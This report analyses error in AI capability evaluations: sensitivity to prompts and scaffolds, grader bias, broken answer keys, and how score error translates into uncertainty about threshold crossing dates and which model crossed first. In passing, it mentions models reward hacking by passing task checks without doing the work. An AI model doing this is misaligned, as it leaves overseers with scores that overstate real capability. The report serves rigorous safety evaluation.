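Messing tried a fifth wording of the MMLU prompt that left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off before they reached an answer. Marking these responses as wrong would have raised the prompt's share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%. Messing excluded the wording because it no longer asked for the same kind of answer.

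Bad marking explains only part of the variation in scores. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the prompts of six multiple-choice tests without changing the correct answers. For each kind of alteration, the table gives the largest fall in score from the original prompt, in points.

| Alteration | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Typos, split words and similar changes | 6.5 | 9.3 |
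| Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Extra spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 |

These numbers are somewhat too high as estimates of the prompt's effect, because Romanou and colleagues ran each version once and the worst of several noisy scores tends to be low partly by chance. The row for typos also matters little for a hazard test, because its developers can proofread it. The 5.7-point difference that paraphrasing made to GPT-5's score is harder to dismiss, although the model ran with minimal reasoning, which is a weak setup.

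It isn't clear whether more reasoning makes scores less sensitive to changes in wording. Romanou and colleagues found that three common word-level changes lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 2.8 points without step-by-step reasoning and 2.4 points with it. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that keyboard typos lowered GPT-5.4's score by an average of 14.7 points in its thinking mode, more than in its standard mode. The difference between the modes is uncertain because each task had only 100 questions.

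Scores varied least on law-school admission questions. According to *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5's and Claude Opus 4's scores on 1,037 questions each stayed within 2 points whether the model had no special prompt, an expert persona or a fixed answer format. But the strongest models got 97–99% of these questions right, which leaves little room for any prompt to make a difference. A model near a 50% threshold has many more items that it could get either right or wrong.

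Part of the disagreement disappears when we separate the prompt's effect on single items from its effect on the total score. For the two commercial models, Romanou and colleagues attribute more than a quarter of the variance in right and wrong answers to the prompt, though this share includes run-to-run noise. Hua and colleagues found, using human markers, that all twelve wordings gave the same result on only 73% of questions, and on 52% of the hard science questions in GPQA Diamond. Yet the totals barely moved, because a new wording turned some wrong answers right and some right answers wrong. In the formula, these changes belong to σ²(ip), whose contribution to the total shrinks as the test grows, leaving σ²(p) as the term that moves the total.

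For a current model with a clear prompt and reliable grading, changing the wording therefore usually moves the total by only a point or two, compared with the 5 points of noise from running 100 items once each. A tester should still try several wordings, because GPT-5's result shows that a model can be more sensitive than this.

### Scaffolds and evaluation systems

An agent's score depends on its scaffold as well as the wording of the prompt. Messing reanalysed 22,198 attempts by 17 models, under six scaffolds, at the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Some models did better with one scaffold and others with another, and these differences had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The published error bars separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard, but error bars that also accounted for the choice of tasks and scaffold separated none.

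METR measured such an effect when it moved from its own evaluation system, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source one from AISI. It tested five models on the same tasks with both systems.

| Model | 50% horizon under Vivaria, minutes | Under Inspect, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

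The confidence intervals are much wider than any of these gaps. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they run from 56 to 247 minutes under Vivaria and from 71 to 437 minutes under Inspect. But they include uncertainty from the choice of tasks, which was the same in both systems, so they shouldn't be used to judge whether the system made a difference. METR instead ran a paired t-test for each model, comparing its success rate on each task under the two systems.

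GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria. If the systems were equivalent, two or more of five such tests would be significant only about 2% of the time, so the effect is probably real. METR suspects that Vivaria's scaffold, including its prompts, helped these two models perform slightly better. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon changed by a larger factor than o3's, and in the opposite direction, yet its test was not significant. The suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, so a few lucky runs on long tasks could lengthen the fitted horizon without changing the average success rate much.

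The gap nearly disappeared on METR's larger suite, where o3's time horizon was 116 minutes under Vivaria and 119 under Inspect. The evaluation system therefore seems to be a minor source of error in METR's horizons, although this second comparison included only three models.

### Computing resources

An agent's score also depends on the memory, processors and time it is given. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) puts the effect at several percentage points, sometimes more than the gap between the leading models. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), a summary of that work, describes a test of six resource levels on Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which scores at the highest and lowest levels differed by 6 points. A tester needs several runs at each level to confirm a gap of that size, because Bjarnason and colleagues found that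 runs of an identical setup differed by up to 6 points.

Giving agents up to about three times the computing resources that a task specifies mainly prevents spurious failures, such as a program crashing for lack of memory. Resources beyond that help agents solve tasks they could not solve before. Testers should remove spurious failures because they are errors. The further gains reflect real ability with a bigger computer, so testers have to decide how big a computer the threshold assumes.

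The Terminal-Bench team followed Anthropic's method for version 4.0, running the tasks with ample resources and then choosing limits that did not affect the results. Timeouts and errors became rarer, and most of those that remain are refusals by the model or answers that exceed the length limit. On a hazard test, refusals need special care because a model that declines to plan an attack may still be able to do so.

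### Why more items cannot settle a disagreement between graders

If a model does the grading, its prompt is also part of the setup. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two equivalent wordings of a grader's instructions on ten questions. GPT-4o-mini preferred the same answer under both wordings on eight questions, and GPT-4.1-mini on seven. These are small, older models, and the 95% interval for eight out of ten is 44% to 97%, so the result is a reason to check the grader's wording but not a reliable estimate of its effect.

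Anand studied a problem that remains however many items a test has. Some graders favour some systems, where a system is a model with a particular prompt. A grader might, for example, give extra credit for long answers, which would help a talkative model on every item. With s for systems and one run per combination, the error variance when comparing systems is:

σ²(error) = σ²(si)/n + σ²(sg)/M + σ²(sig, r)/nM

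The last term combines the three-way interaction with run-to-run noise. As n grows, every term vanishes except σ²(sg)/M. With a single grader, the share of the variance in measured scores that reflects real differences between systems therefore cannot rise above a ceiling:

ceiling = σ²(s) / ( σ²(s) + σ²(sg) )

To measure this ceiling, nine models graded the answers of at least 42 systems on a scale from 0 to 5, three times each, on four sets of questions. The ceilings ran from 0.60 to 0.79. Three of the graders were included only as probes: a deliberately weak model, an outdated one, and a second copy of a model already on the panel. Without them, the ceilings rose to between 0.80 and 0.93. The size of the problem thus depends heavily on which graders a tester considers using.

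With unlimited items and one grader from the full panel, the smallest difference Anand could reliably detect between two systems was between 0.40 and 1.09 points out of 5. This implies that a single system's score varies with the match between grader and system, with a standard deviation of roughly 3 to 8 points out of 100. For comparison, item-sampling error is 2.9 points on 100 independent items when the system's chances of success on them are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

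A grader's general severity adds error when a tester compares one model's score with a fixed threshold such as 50%. When the same grader marks two systems, severity affects both scores and cancels out of the comparison, which is why σ²(g) does not appear in Anand's formula. The tester can correct for severity by having the same grader mark answers from human experts and setting the threshold relative to their score, but any favouritism towards particular systems would remain.

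Adding graders reduces this error, but better instructions may reduce the number of graders needed. On MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, Anand replaced a generic marking scheme with the benchmark's own, which uses a ten-point scale and provides reference answers for some questions. The ceiling rose from 0.62 to 0.80, and the number of graders needed for a reliability of 0.8 with thirty questions fell from 18 to 3.

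Asking graders which of two answers was better, instead of asking for a mark, raised the ceiling to 0.99. However, the answer they saw first won 8.6 percentage points more often, so the tester has to present every pair in both orders. A hazard test could use this method by comparing the model's answers with an expert's and setting the threshold as a win rate.

Adding graders helps only to the extent that their errors differ. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons. The models agreed with one another more than with trained human raters, and combining their ratings made them match the pupils' actual progress less well. The statistical point also applies in domains as different as biological weapons. If M graders share a bias b, the average squared error of their mean score is b² plus the variance of their disagreements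 divided by M, so adding graders doesn't reduce b².

### Wrong answer keys and broken tasks

A wrong answer key or a faulty checking program is a shared error too, because it marks every model's correct solution as a failure. If a share w of the items is broken and a model can solve a share a of all items, its expected score is a(1 − w). With one item in ten broken, a model that can solve 55% scores 49.5% and appears to be below a 50% threshold. Repeating the runs doesn't correct this, and neither does adding new items with the same rate of mistakes.

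Such faults can be common even in a widely used test. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks (31%). Some instructions demanded too much, some checks were too loose or incomplete, and some tasks no longer worked properly because outside software had changed since their release. After the repairs, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points.

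The repairs hardly changed the ranking of the agents, with a correlation of 0.958 between the old and new orders, so they matter little for a leaderboard. But they could change a crossing date, because an agent that scored 45% before the repairs could score 57% after them. The date would then depend on which version of the test the threshold refers to.

Faults can also raise scores. When METR revised its tasks for the larger suite, it removed or changed some because a model could pass the check without doing the work, a behaviour known as reward hacking. Including such tasks makes the estimated date of a threshold crossing too early.

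Measuring these errors requires an audit. If an expert checks 50 randomly chosen items and finds five wrong keys, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of wrong keys in the whole test is 4% to 21%. That range is enough to show a problem but too wide to correct the score, so the tester has to check the remaining items too. Items that every strong model fails are a sensible place to start.

### The average setup or the best one

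Messing's formula treats wordings and scaffolds as random draws from a larger pool and describes the average score over that pool. That average is a reasonable target for estimating how a model will perform for ordinary users. Some researchers prefer the worst prompt's score, which Romanou and colleagues mention as a proposed lower bound on capability. Neither score is right for a threshold of dangerous capability if the concern is what a determined user could obtain, because an attacker who finds a prompt that works can keep using it.

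Suppose a model's true scores under five setups are 38%, 42%, 45%, 47% and 53%, and the threshold is 50%. A tester who averages them gets 45% and records no crossing, even though the model already passes the threshold for a user with the best setup. Testing fifty more setups of the same quality would make the average more precise and the tester more confident in the wrong conclusion. Weak setups bias the result here, always making the estimated crossing date too late.

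The effect can be large, as GPT-4 Turbo's results with the Project Naptime tools showed. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) gives a more recent example from legal classification. With several solved examples in the prompt, GPT-5.4 scored between 36% and 67% on five tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 each scored above 87% on all five.

On one task, GPT-5.4 answered "yes" 98.7% of the time, although only about half the correct answers were "yes". With a simpler prompt that left out the examples, it answered "yes" 45.5% of the time and its performance recovered. The first prompt suited the two Claude models but not GPT-5.4. A laboratory that used that prompt for every model would have badly underrated GPT-5.4, even though it tested all the models the same way.

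Taking the best score also biases the result upward, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually a lucky one. For leaderboards, Messing calculates the expected excess by multiplying the standard deviation of the noise by the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are scores. If five equally good setups were each run once on 100 items, with run-to-run noise of 4.1 points, the best score would be about 4.7 points too high on average. The tester can remove this excess by choosing the setup on one set of runs and measuring it on fresh ones. On the ability reading of a threshold, the fresh runs should also use new items, because the chosen setup may happen to suit the old ones.

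Testers can choose the prompt, scaffold and computer that give the highest score, because a user could choose them too. They should choose graders for accuracy, because a generous grader raises the score without making an attack work. This means averaging over several graders and checking them against human experts. Testers should also fix crashes and wrong answer keys.

"Best" also needs a limit, because a well-funded laboratory can search for a better setup longer than an amateur can. If the threshold concerns people with basic technical skills, a score from a setup that took a team of engineers six months to build overstates what those people could do alone, unless somebody publishes the setup. The tester therefore has to state whose effort the test imitates and how much searching that allows.

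Even then, somebody may later find a better setup. The standard error doesn't account for this because it covers only the setups the tester tried.

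## Turning an error in the score into an error in the date

How many months a 5-point error is worth depends on how fast the best models are improving. Near the threshold, we can treat their true score s as a straight line that rises by b points a year and reaches the threshold T on the date t*:

s(t) = T + b(t − t*)

If the test scores every model e points too high, the measured line is s(t) + e. It reaches T when b(t − t*) = −e, which is e/b years before the true date. If the scores are too low, the measured date is late by the same amount. A typical error in the score therefore converts as follows:

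SE(date) = SE(score) / slope at the threshold

For example, if scores rise 30 points a year and the standard error of a score is 5 points, as on a test of 100 independent items with one run each, the standard error of the date is 5/30 of a year, or 2.0 months. The 95% interval extends about 4 months either way.

The rule is exact when the error is the same for every model, because such an error shifts the measured line without changing its slope. Errors that differ between models also change the slope, which can make the date much less precise.

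### The same noise at a faster pace

The faster the best models improve, the smaller the error in the date that a given error in the score causes. Scores rose quickly on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which models have to work out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at the test's launch in March 2026, scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September, on the standard setup that ARC Prize uses to compare companies. At that pace of more than 120 points a year, a standard error of 5 points in the score equals about two weeks in the date.

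The test's own error is similar in size. These scores come from a set of 55 games, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. If the games are independent, a score of 62.7% has a standard error of at most 6.5 points, which corresponds to an error of less than three weeks in the date.

Strictly, the rule needs the slope at the threshold, which for a threshold of 50% is steeper than the average since March. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.2% for that model on 24 July. Over the next 41 days, the best score rose 32.5 points to Astra's 62.7%, a rate of 290 points a year. Part of that gain comes from reasoning effort, because ARC Prize tested Opus 5 only at the "high" setting and Astra scored 62.7% at "max". At "high", Astra scored 54.8%, which gives a rate of 220 points a year. At these rates, a 5-point error in the score becomes an error of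 six to eight days in the date.

Some errors matter even when progress is fast. Astra scored 99.9% with a setup that uses OpenAI's own features for managing long conversations, 37 points more than with the other setup. At the average pace since March, that gap equals about three months of progress. ARC Prize has also reworded its standard prompt since the launch to invite models to carry notes forward, so some of the measured rise may come from the new wording.

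The scoring rule also affects the slope. On each level of a game, a model's score depends on the square of its efficiency, so a model that takes ten times as many actions as the human baseline gets 1%, and one that takes twice as many gets 25%. Halving the number of actions adds 3 points for the first model and 75 for the second. This stretches the noise as well as the slope, so a slope in points a year means little without the standard error of the same test.

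The rule also assumes that the best score rises smoothly, but in practice it jumps when a company releases a model. If Opus 5 and Astra were the only two candidates, Astra would still be the first to cross a 45% threshold even if either score were off by 5 points. The rule estimates how far an error moves a date on a trend line. When the date is instead the release date of the first model to cross the threshold, an error either leaves it unchanged or moves it to another model's release date.

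### Thresholds near the top or bottom of the scale

Scores on a fixed test tend to follow an S-shaped curve over time, rising slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again as models run out of items to solve. If the curve is logistic, its slope at a score s is k·s(1 − s), where k sets the overall pace. The slope is greatest at 50%, where it equals k/4. With k = 1.2 a year, the slope is 30 percentage points a year at 50% but less than 6 at 95%.

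The noise, √(s(1 − s)/n) for n independent items with one run each, shrinks near the ends too. Dividing it by the slope gives:

SE(date) = 1 / ( k·√( n·s(1 − s) ) )

As s approaches 0 or 1, the slope falls in proportion to s(1 − s) but the noise falls only in proportion to the square root of s(1 − s), so the date becomes less precise. The table shows the result for 100 independent items and k = 1.2.

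| Threshold | Slope, points a year | Standard error, points | Error in the date, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 20% or 80% | 19.2 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| 10% or 90% | 10.8 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 5% or 95% | 5.7 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| 2% or 98% | 2.4 | 1.4 | 7.1 |

A developer that sets a threshold at 5% for an early warning therefore gets a date less than half as precise as it would get at 50%. The low threshold may still be better, because the warning comes much earlier.

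Errors that don't shrink near 0% and 100% distort dates more. If a prompt lowers every model's score by 2 points, the error is equivalent to 0.8 months at a 50% threshold and about 4 months at 95%. Because the score curve bends, the shift also depends on the error's direction. At a 95% threshold, scores that are 2 points too low make the date 5.3 months late, because the true score must reach 97%, while scores that are 2 points too high make it 3.6 months early. If 5% of the items have wrong answer keys, a perfect model scores 95%, so a 96% threshold has no crossing date.

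### Time horizons

Time horizons grow by doubling, so the rule works on a logarithmic scale. If the horizon doubles every D days, the slope is one doubling per D days. An estimate that is wrong by a factor f is wrong by log₂ f doublings, which gives:

shift in days = log₂(f) × D

An error of a factor of two moves the date by exactly one doubling time, whatever the threshold.

In January 2026 METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 214 minutes, with a 95% interval from 117 to 480. If the point estimate is right, the best models reached 214 minutes when GPT-5 was released in August 2025. A true horizon of 480 minutes would be 2.24 times as long, or 1.17 doublings, so the best models would have reached 214 minutes before GPT-5. METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, which moves the date about 152 days earlier, into March. If the true horizon was 117 minutes, it was too short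 by a factor of 1.83, or 0.87 doublings, and the date moves about 114 days later, to the end of November.

METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024. At that rate, the same interval runs from about 103 days earlier to 77 days later. It covers fewer days because each doubling takes less time, while the uncertainty about GPT-5 is unchanged.

These intervals include uncertainty from the choice of tasks, which can change a horizon considerably. When METR moved to its larger suite, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes. At 131 days per doubling, that increase corresponds to 83 days of progress. One of the main researchers behind the measure thinks many people overstate its precision (METR, 2026).

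The January figures also predate METR's correction of its fits. As METR (2026) explains, the fitting procedure penalized steep curves, which made every model's success rate appear to fall too gradually as tasks got longer. For strong models, this moved the 50% point towards longer tasks. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less. At the slower doubling time, a 20% cut moves the estimated date when the best models passed a given length 42 days later.

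The same analysis estimates how much other choices matter, mostly for Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon of any model at the time. This report adds the conversion to days.

| Source of uncertainty | Change in the 50% horizon | Days, doubling every 131 | Days, doubling every 89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | often a factor of 2 either way | 131 | 89 |
| Leaving out publicly available tasks | −40% | 96 | 65 |
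| Another shape for the success curve | up to −35% | 81 | 55 |
| Noise in the human task times | roughly −30% | 67 | 46 |
| Removing the penalty | up to −20% | 42 | 29 |

The noise in human times is hard to correct for. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. METR can't rule out that this noise has no effect on the longest horizons, or that correcting for it would cut them by 60%.

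All these changes except the choice of tasks shorten recent horizons and so make dates later. They can also add up. Using only private tasks and correcting for noisy human times cuts Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 5 hours 20 minutes, which moves the date 153 days later at the slower doubling time. The changes also lengthen the doubling time, because they affect recent models more than older ones. The slope in the conversion rule is therefore itself an estimate.

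### When the slope is uncertain

METR's 95% interval for the 131-day doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days. Across that interval, the 152-day shift for GPT-5 ranges from 125 to 188 days. This range is tolerable because the threshold in the example is GPT-5's own horizon, so reaching it requires no extrapolation. The further the threshold is from the latest score, the more an error in the slope affects the date.

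Suppose the best model scores 35% today and the threshold is 50%. If the score rises 30 points a year, the remaining 15 points take 6 months. At 50 points a year they take 3.6 months, and at 10 points a year they take 18. An error of 20 points a year in the slope can therefore move the projected date about two months earlier or a year later.

The waiting time is a ratio of two estimates, the remaining distance d and the slope b. Fieller's theorem, a standard result in statistics, gives a confidence interval for such a ratio. It keeps every waiting time τ for which the measured values are compatible with d = τb. If the two errors are independent, the condition is:

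(d − τb)² ≤ z²(σ_d² + τ²σ_b²)

Here σ_d and σ_b are the standard errors of the distance and the slope, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The limits are the two solutions of the quadratic equation in τ. With d = 15 points, σ_d = 5 points and b = 30 points a year, they are:

| Standard error of the slope, points a year | 95% interval for the crossing, from today |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 to 9.9 months |
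| 5 | 2.0 to 11.4 months |
| 10 | 1.9 to 19 months |
| 15 | 1.7 months to 25 years |
| 20 | 1.6 months, with no upper limit |

The earliest date hardly moves, because no plausible slope is steep enough to bring it much closer. The latest date runs away as the slope's own interval approaches zero. In the last row, that interval goes from −9 to 69 points a year, so the data can't exclude that progress has stopped and that the models will never reach 50%. (Strictly, the interval in that row also contains dates more than a year and a half ago, when a falling line would have crossed the threshold.)

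*Ratios* (2007), a guide to such intervals, states the general condition that the limits are finite only if the denominator differs significantly from zero. *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) suggests that practitioners often use improvised methods instead because an unbounded interval looks like a mistake. Both works cite a proof that any method that always produces finite limits can miss its stated confidence level by an arbitrarily large amount. This applies to a forecaster who always reports a date with a finite margin of error, such as "six months, plus or minus four".

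Ordinary test noise can easily produce a slope error of 15 points a year. If two models released six months apart score 20% and 35%, each with an independent standard error of 5 points, the slope between them is 30 points a year with a standard error of 14. The errors in distance and slope are also correlated, because a lucky result for the newer model both shortens the remaining distance and steepens the line. Fieller's full formula accounts for this correlation and gives an interval of 1.2 months to 9.6 years, around a best estimate of 6 months. If both models attempted the same items, part of the error is shared and cancels out of the slope, which narrows the interval.

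The slope of METR's trend since 2023 is estimated much more precisely. The interval for the doubling time corresponds to a slope error of about 10%, and accounting for this error with Fieller's method would widen the GPT-5 interval by only about 2%. The simple rule is good enough for a date close to well-measured scores on a long trend.

### Thresholds on the rate of progress

Some thresholds concern the slope itself. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each have a threshold for AI that automates AI research, and all three refer to faster progress. Anthropic's mentions a doubling of the rate of progress, plausibly due to automation. OpenAI's mentions developing a new generation of models in one fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common version, which a company crosses when its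 models improve at least five times faster than the earlier trend for at least three months.

The test of Claude Mythos Preview measures progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. On Anthropic's version of the index, Mythos scored 161, Opus 4.6 152 and Opus 4.5 145. The baseline is the 16.4 points a year that Anthropic's models gained between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

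Opus 4.6 came out only 61 days before Mythos. A gain of nine points in that time is a rate of 54 points a year, or 3.3 times the baseline. Because the gap is less than three months, Anterola and colleagues use Opus 4.5, which came out 134 days before Mythos, for their main test. This gives a rate of 44 points a year, or 2.7 times the baseline. They conclude that Mythos does not cross the threshold, but they do not carry error bars through the calculation.

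The standard error of a rate between two scores is:

SE(rate) = √( SE₁² + SE₂² ) / time between the scores

Over 61 days, a 1-point error in one score changes the rate by 6 points a year. Anterola and colleagues read the scores from a chart in a PDF, which could alone cause an error of that size. If we assume each score has a standard error of 2 points, the rate has a standard error of 17 points a year, which is larger than the baseline trend. The multiple is again a ratio of two estimates, so its interval comes from Fieller's theorem.

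| Mythos compared with | Days apart | Multiple of the baseline | 95% interval with 2-point errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 61 | 3.3 | 1.2 to 6.3 |
| Opus 4.5 | 134 | 2.7 | 1.6 to 4.5 |

The 61-day comparison can't distinguish progress slightly above trend from progress beyond the threshold, so the three-month minimum is a sensible precaution. The main test is clearer because Mythos would have needed another 14 points to reach five times the baseline. Errors of this size therefore don't change that test's conclusion.

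The errors may be larger than 2 points. Anthropic describes the error bars on Mythos's score as "quite large", because few benchmarks are hard enough to measure it precisely. Anthropic calculated these bars by recomputing the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. For a simple average, the spread of results from such subsamples is only about half the true sampling error, because any two subsamples share most of their data. If the same holds for the index, the real uncertainty is about twice as large as the bars show.

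Anthropic's test fits two straight lines to its models' scores and divides the later slope by the earlier one. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3 depending on where Anthropic placed the break between the lines, so that choice alone determined whether the rate of progress had doubled. Anthropic judged that Mythos had not crossed its threshold, mainly because the model did not seem close to replacing the company's senior researchers. Anthropic also traced the gains it could identify to human research.

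A result can also fall very close to the threshold for detection. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method behind the index, looked for past acceleration and found that progress sped up by a factor of 1.95 in April 2024. A detection required a factor of 2, so a slope about 2% steeper after that date would have qualified.

The five-times rule's high multiple makes up for its short window. Anterola and colleagues show that five times the baseline for three months gives the same extra progress as twice the baseline for a year. Either way, the company ends up 16.4 points above trend, and the tester compares two scores with the same errors. The two rules therefore distinguish acceleration from the old trend equally well, but the five-times rule does so nine months sooner.

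To find the error in the date when a rate crosses a threshold, the tester divides the error in the rate by how fast the rate is changing. Suppose progress speeds up steadily from the baseline rate to five times that rate over two years, so the multiple rises by 2 a year. With a three-month window and 2-point errors, the multiple has a standard error of about 0.7, even if the baseline is known exactly. The crossing date then has a standard error of about 4 months, twice that of the score threshold in the first example.

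## Deciding which model was the first to cross

To get a crossing date from a series of scores, a tester needs a rule for declaring that a model has crossed. There are three obvious candidates:

- Score rule: declare a crossing when the measured score reaches the threshold.
- Proof rule: declare a crossing when the whole confidence interval lies above the threshold.
- Precautionary rule: declare a crossing as soon as the interval no longer lies wholly below the threshold.

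The proof and precautionary rules each use only one end of the interval, so 95% confidence requires a distance of 1.64 standard errors from the threshold instead of 2. With a threshold of 50% and a standard error of 5 points, the precautionary rule triggers at a measured score of 41.8% and the proof rule at 58.2%. The table shows how often a tester using each rule declares a crossing.

| True score | Precautionary rule | Score rule | Proof rule |
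|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 36% | 2% | under 1% |
| 45% | 74% | 16% | under 1% |
| 50% | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| 55% | over 99% | 84% | 26% |
| 60% | over 99% | 98% | 64% |

A tester who follows the proof rule rarely raises a false alarm but misses a model with a true score of 55% three times out of four. A tester who follows the precautionary rule almost never misses such a model but raises the alarm for most models with a true score of 45%.

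The right choice depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose that unnecessary safeguards cost a and a missed danger costs c. If p is the probability that the model has crossed, acting is the cheaper choice when p·c is greater than (1 − p)·a, which means:

p > a / (a + c)

If the tester had no idea of the true score before the test, p is 50% when the measured score equals the threshold, so the score rule is right when a missed danger and a false alarm are equally bad. The precautionary rule triggers at p = 5%, which is right when a missed danger is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. The proof rule triggers only at p = 95%, which makes sense only if a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a missed danger, and few people would defend that ratio for a model that might help someone build a biological weapon.

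*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a paper on experiments that measure how much a model helps people do harm, also treats a missed danger as the more serious mistake. It recommends making such studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. The proof rule on a 100-item test falls well short of that standard, because a model needs a true score of about 66% to have a 95% chance of a confirmed crossing.

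The proof rule also gives developers a reason to test poorly. A developer that cuts its test from 100 items to 25 doubles the standard error to 10 points, and its models can then score up to 66% before it has to act. Under the precautionary rule, the developer would have to act at 34% after the same cut, so it has a reason to test well if it wants to avoid unnecessary safeguards. The proof rule is still right for a public claim that a particular model was the first to have a capability, because readers will take such a claim as established.

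### The months in which the test is inconclusive

Dividing these distances by the slope gives the delay. If the best models gain 30 points a year, their true score takes about 3.3 months to rise from 50% to 58.2%, where the proof rule first has an even chance of confirming the crossing. The chance reaches 95% 6.6 months after the crossing.

The precautionary rule has an even chance of triggering when the true score is 41.8%, which is 3.3 months before the crossing. From then until 3.3 months after the crossing, a typical result neither establishes the capability nor rules it out. This inconclusive period of 6.6 months shrinks to about seven weeks if scores rise 120 points a year and grows to 20 months if they rise 10 points a year. Using the ordinary two-sided 95% interval makes all these times about a fifth longer.

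### Many models, many chances to cross by luck

Each new model gives the tester another chance to be wrong. Suppose five models all have true scores of 45%, one standard error below the threshold. Each has a 16% chance of scoring 50% or more. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one appears to cross is:

1 − 0.84⁵ = 58%

A tester who uses the score rule and stops at the first apparent crossing will therefore probably record a date for a crossing that hasn't happened. The proof rule reduces the chance of this to 2%.

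Models tested on the same items share part of their error, which makes a false crossing somewhat less likely. If half the variance of each model's error is shared, the 58% falls to about 41%. But when the shared error is large and positive, several models will appear to cross the threshold together, which may be mistaken for confirmation that they crossed it.

One remedy is to require stronger evidence from each model. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so with five models the proof rule would allow each a 1% chance of a false crossing instead of 5%. The required score rises from 58.2% to 61.6%, and the typical delay grows from 3.3 months to 4.7. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* warns that such strict corrections can hide real risks, and recommends using lenient ones and publishing both the corrected and uncorrected results.

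A tester can also repeat the test with new items whenever a model appears to cross. A model with a true score of 45% passes two independent tests only 2.5% of the time, and there is a 12% chance that at least one of five such models passes both. Requiring a second pass also makes the tester more likely to miss a real crossing, because a model with a true score of 55% passes both tests only 71% of the time. If the capability is dangerous, a developer can add safeguards after the first pass and use the second test to decide whether to keep them.

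The second test needs new items because a rerun on the old ones keeps the same item-sampling error. When the items' chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, a model at 45% that passed once by luck will pass a rerun on the same items about 30% of the time, compared with 16% on new items. If the model always solves some items and never solves the others, every rerun gives the same score, so the model wrongly passes again. A rerun is enough if the threshold is defined as a success rate on that exact set of items.

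### Crossings happen at releases

A model's crossing date is always a release date, so it matters how often the leading model changes. The research organisation Epoch AI has measured how long each top model led its Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Another 17 models had taken the lead by June 2026, and the median time they held it was about seven weeks.

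If releases are evenly spaced seven weeks apart, the first model above the threshold comes out an average of three and a half weeks after the trend line crosses it. At 30 points a year, each new leader is only about 4 points better than the last, which is less than the standard error of a 100-item test. Suppose successive models have true scores of 40%, 44%, 48%, 52%, 56% and so on, with independent errors of 5 points. The model at 52% is the first to cross. The table shows roughly how often a tester who stops at the first declared crossing picks each kind of model.

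| Rule | An earlier model | The right model | A later model | Average error in the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precautionary | 98% | 2% | under 1% | 17 weeks early |
| Score | 43% | 37% | 19% | 3 weeks early |
| Proof | 2% | 10% | 87% | 12 weeks late |

Even the score rule picks the right model only slightly more than a third of the time. The proof rule does much worse because a model 2 points above the threshold rarely scores 58%. A tester who wants to name the first model to cross should use the score rule and report the neighbouring releases as serious alternatives.

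Epoch AI's list of leaders ranks models by their estimated scores, whether or not the differences are statistically significant. Epoch AI acknowledges that some changes at the top fall within the confidence intervals. GPT-5's lead, for example, ended after 61 days, when GPT-5 Pro scored 150.5 against its 150.0, although both models' intervals are at least nine points wide. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 fell short of the lead by 0.3 points. Epoch AI says that counting only significant changes would moderately lengthen several leads.

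Choosing the wrong model shifts the crossing date by the time between the two models' releases. Confusing GPT-5 with GPT-5 Pro moves the date by two months, while confusing GPT-4 with Claude 3 Opus, the model that ended GPT-4's long lead, would move it by almost a year.

### Showing that a capability is absent

Developers often want to claim that a model has not crossed, and a low score on a small test doesn't establish that. For a rare success, such as a complete attack on a network, the simplest evidence is a long series of failures. If the true success rate is r, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − r)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that r is below 5%, a tester needs:

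0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 59

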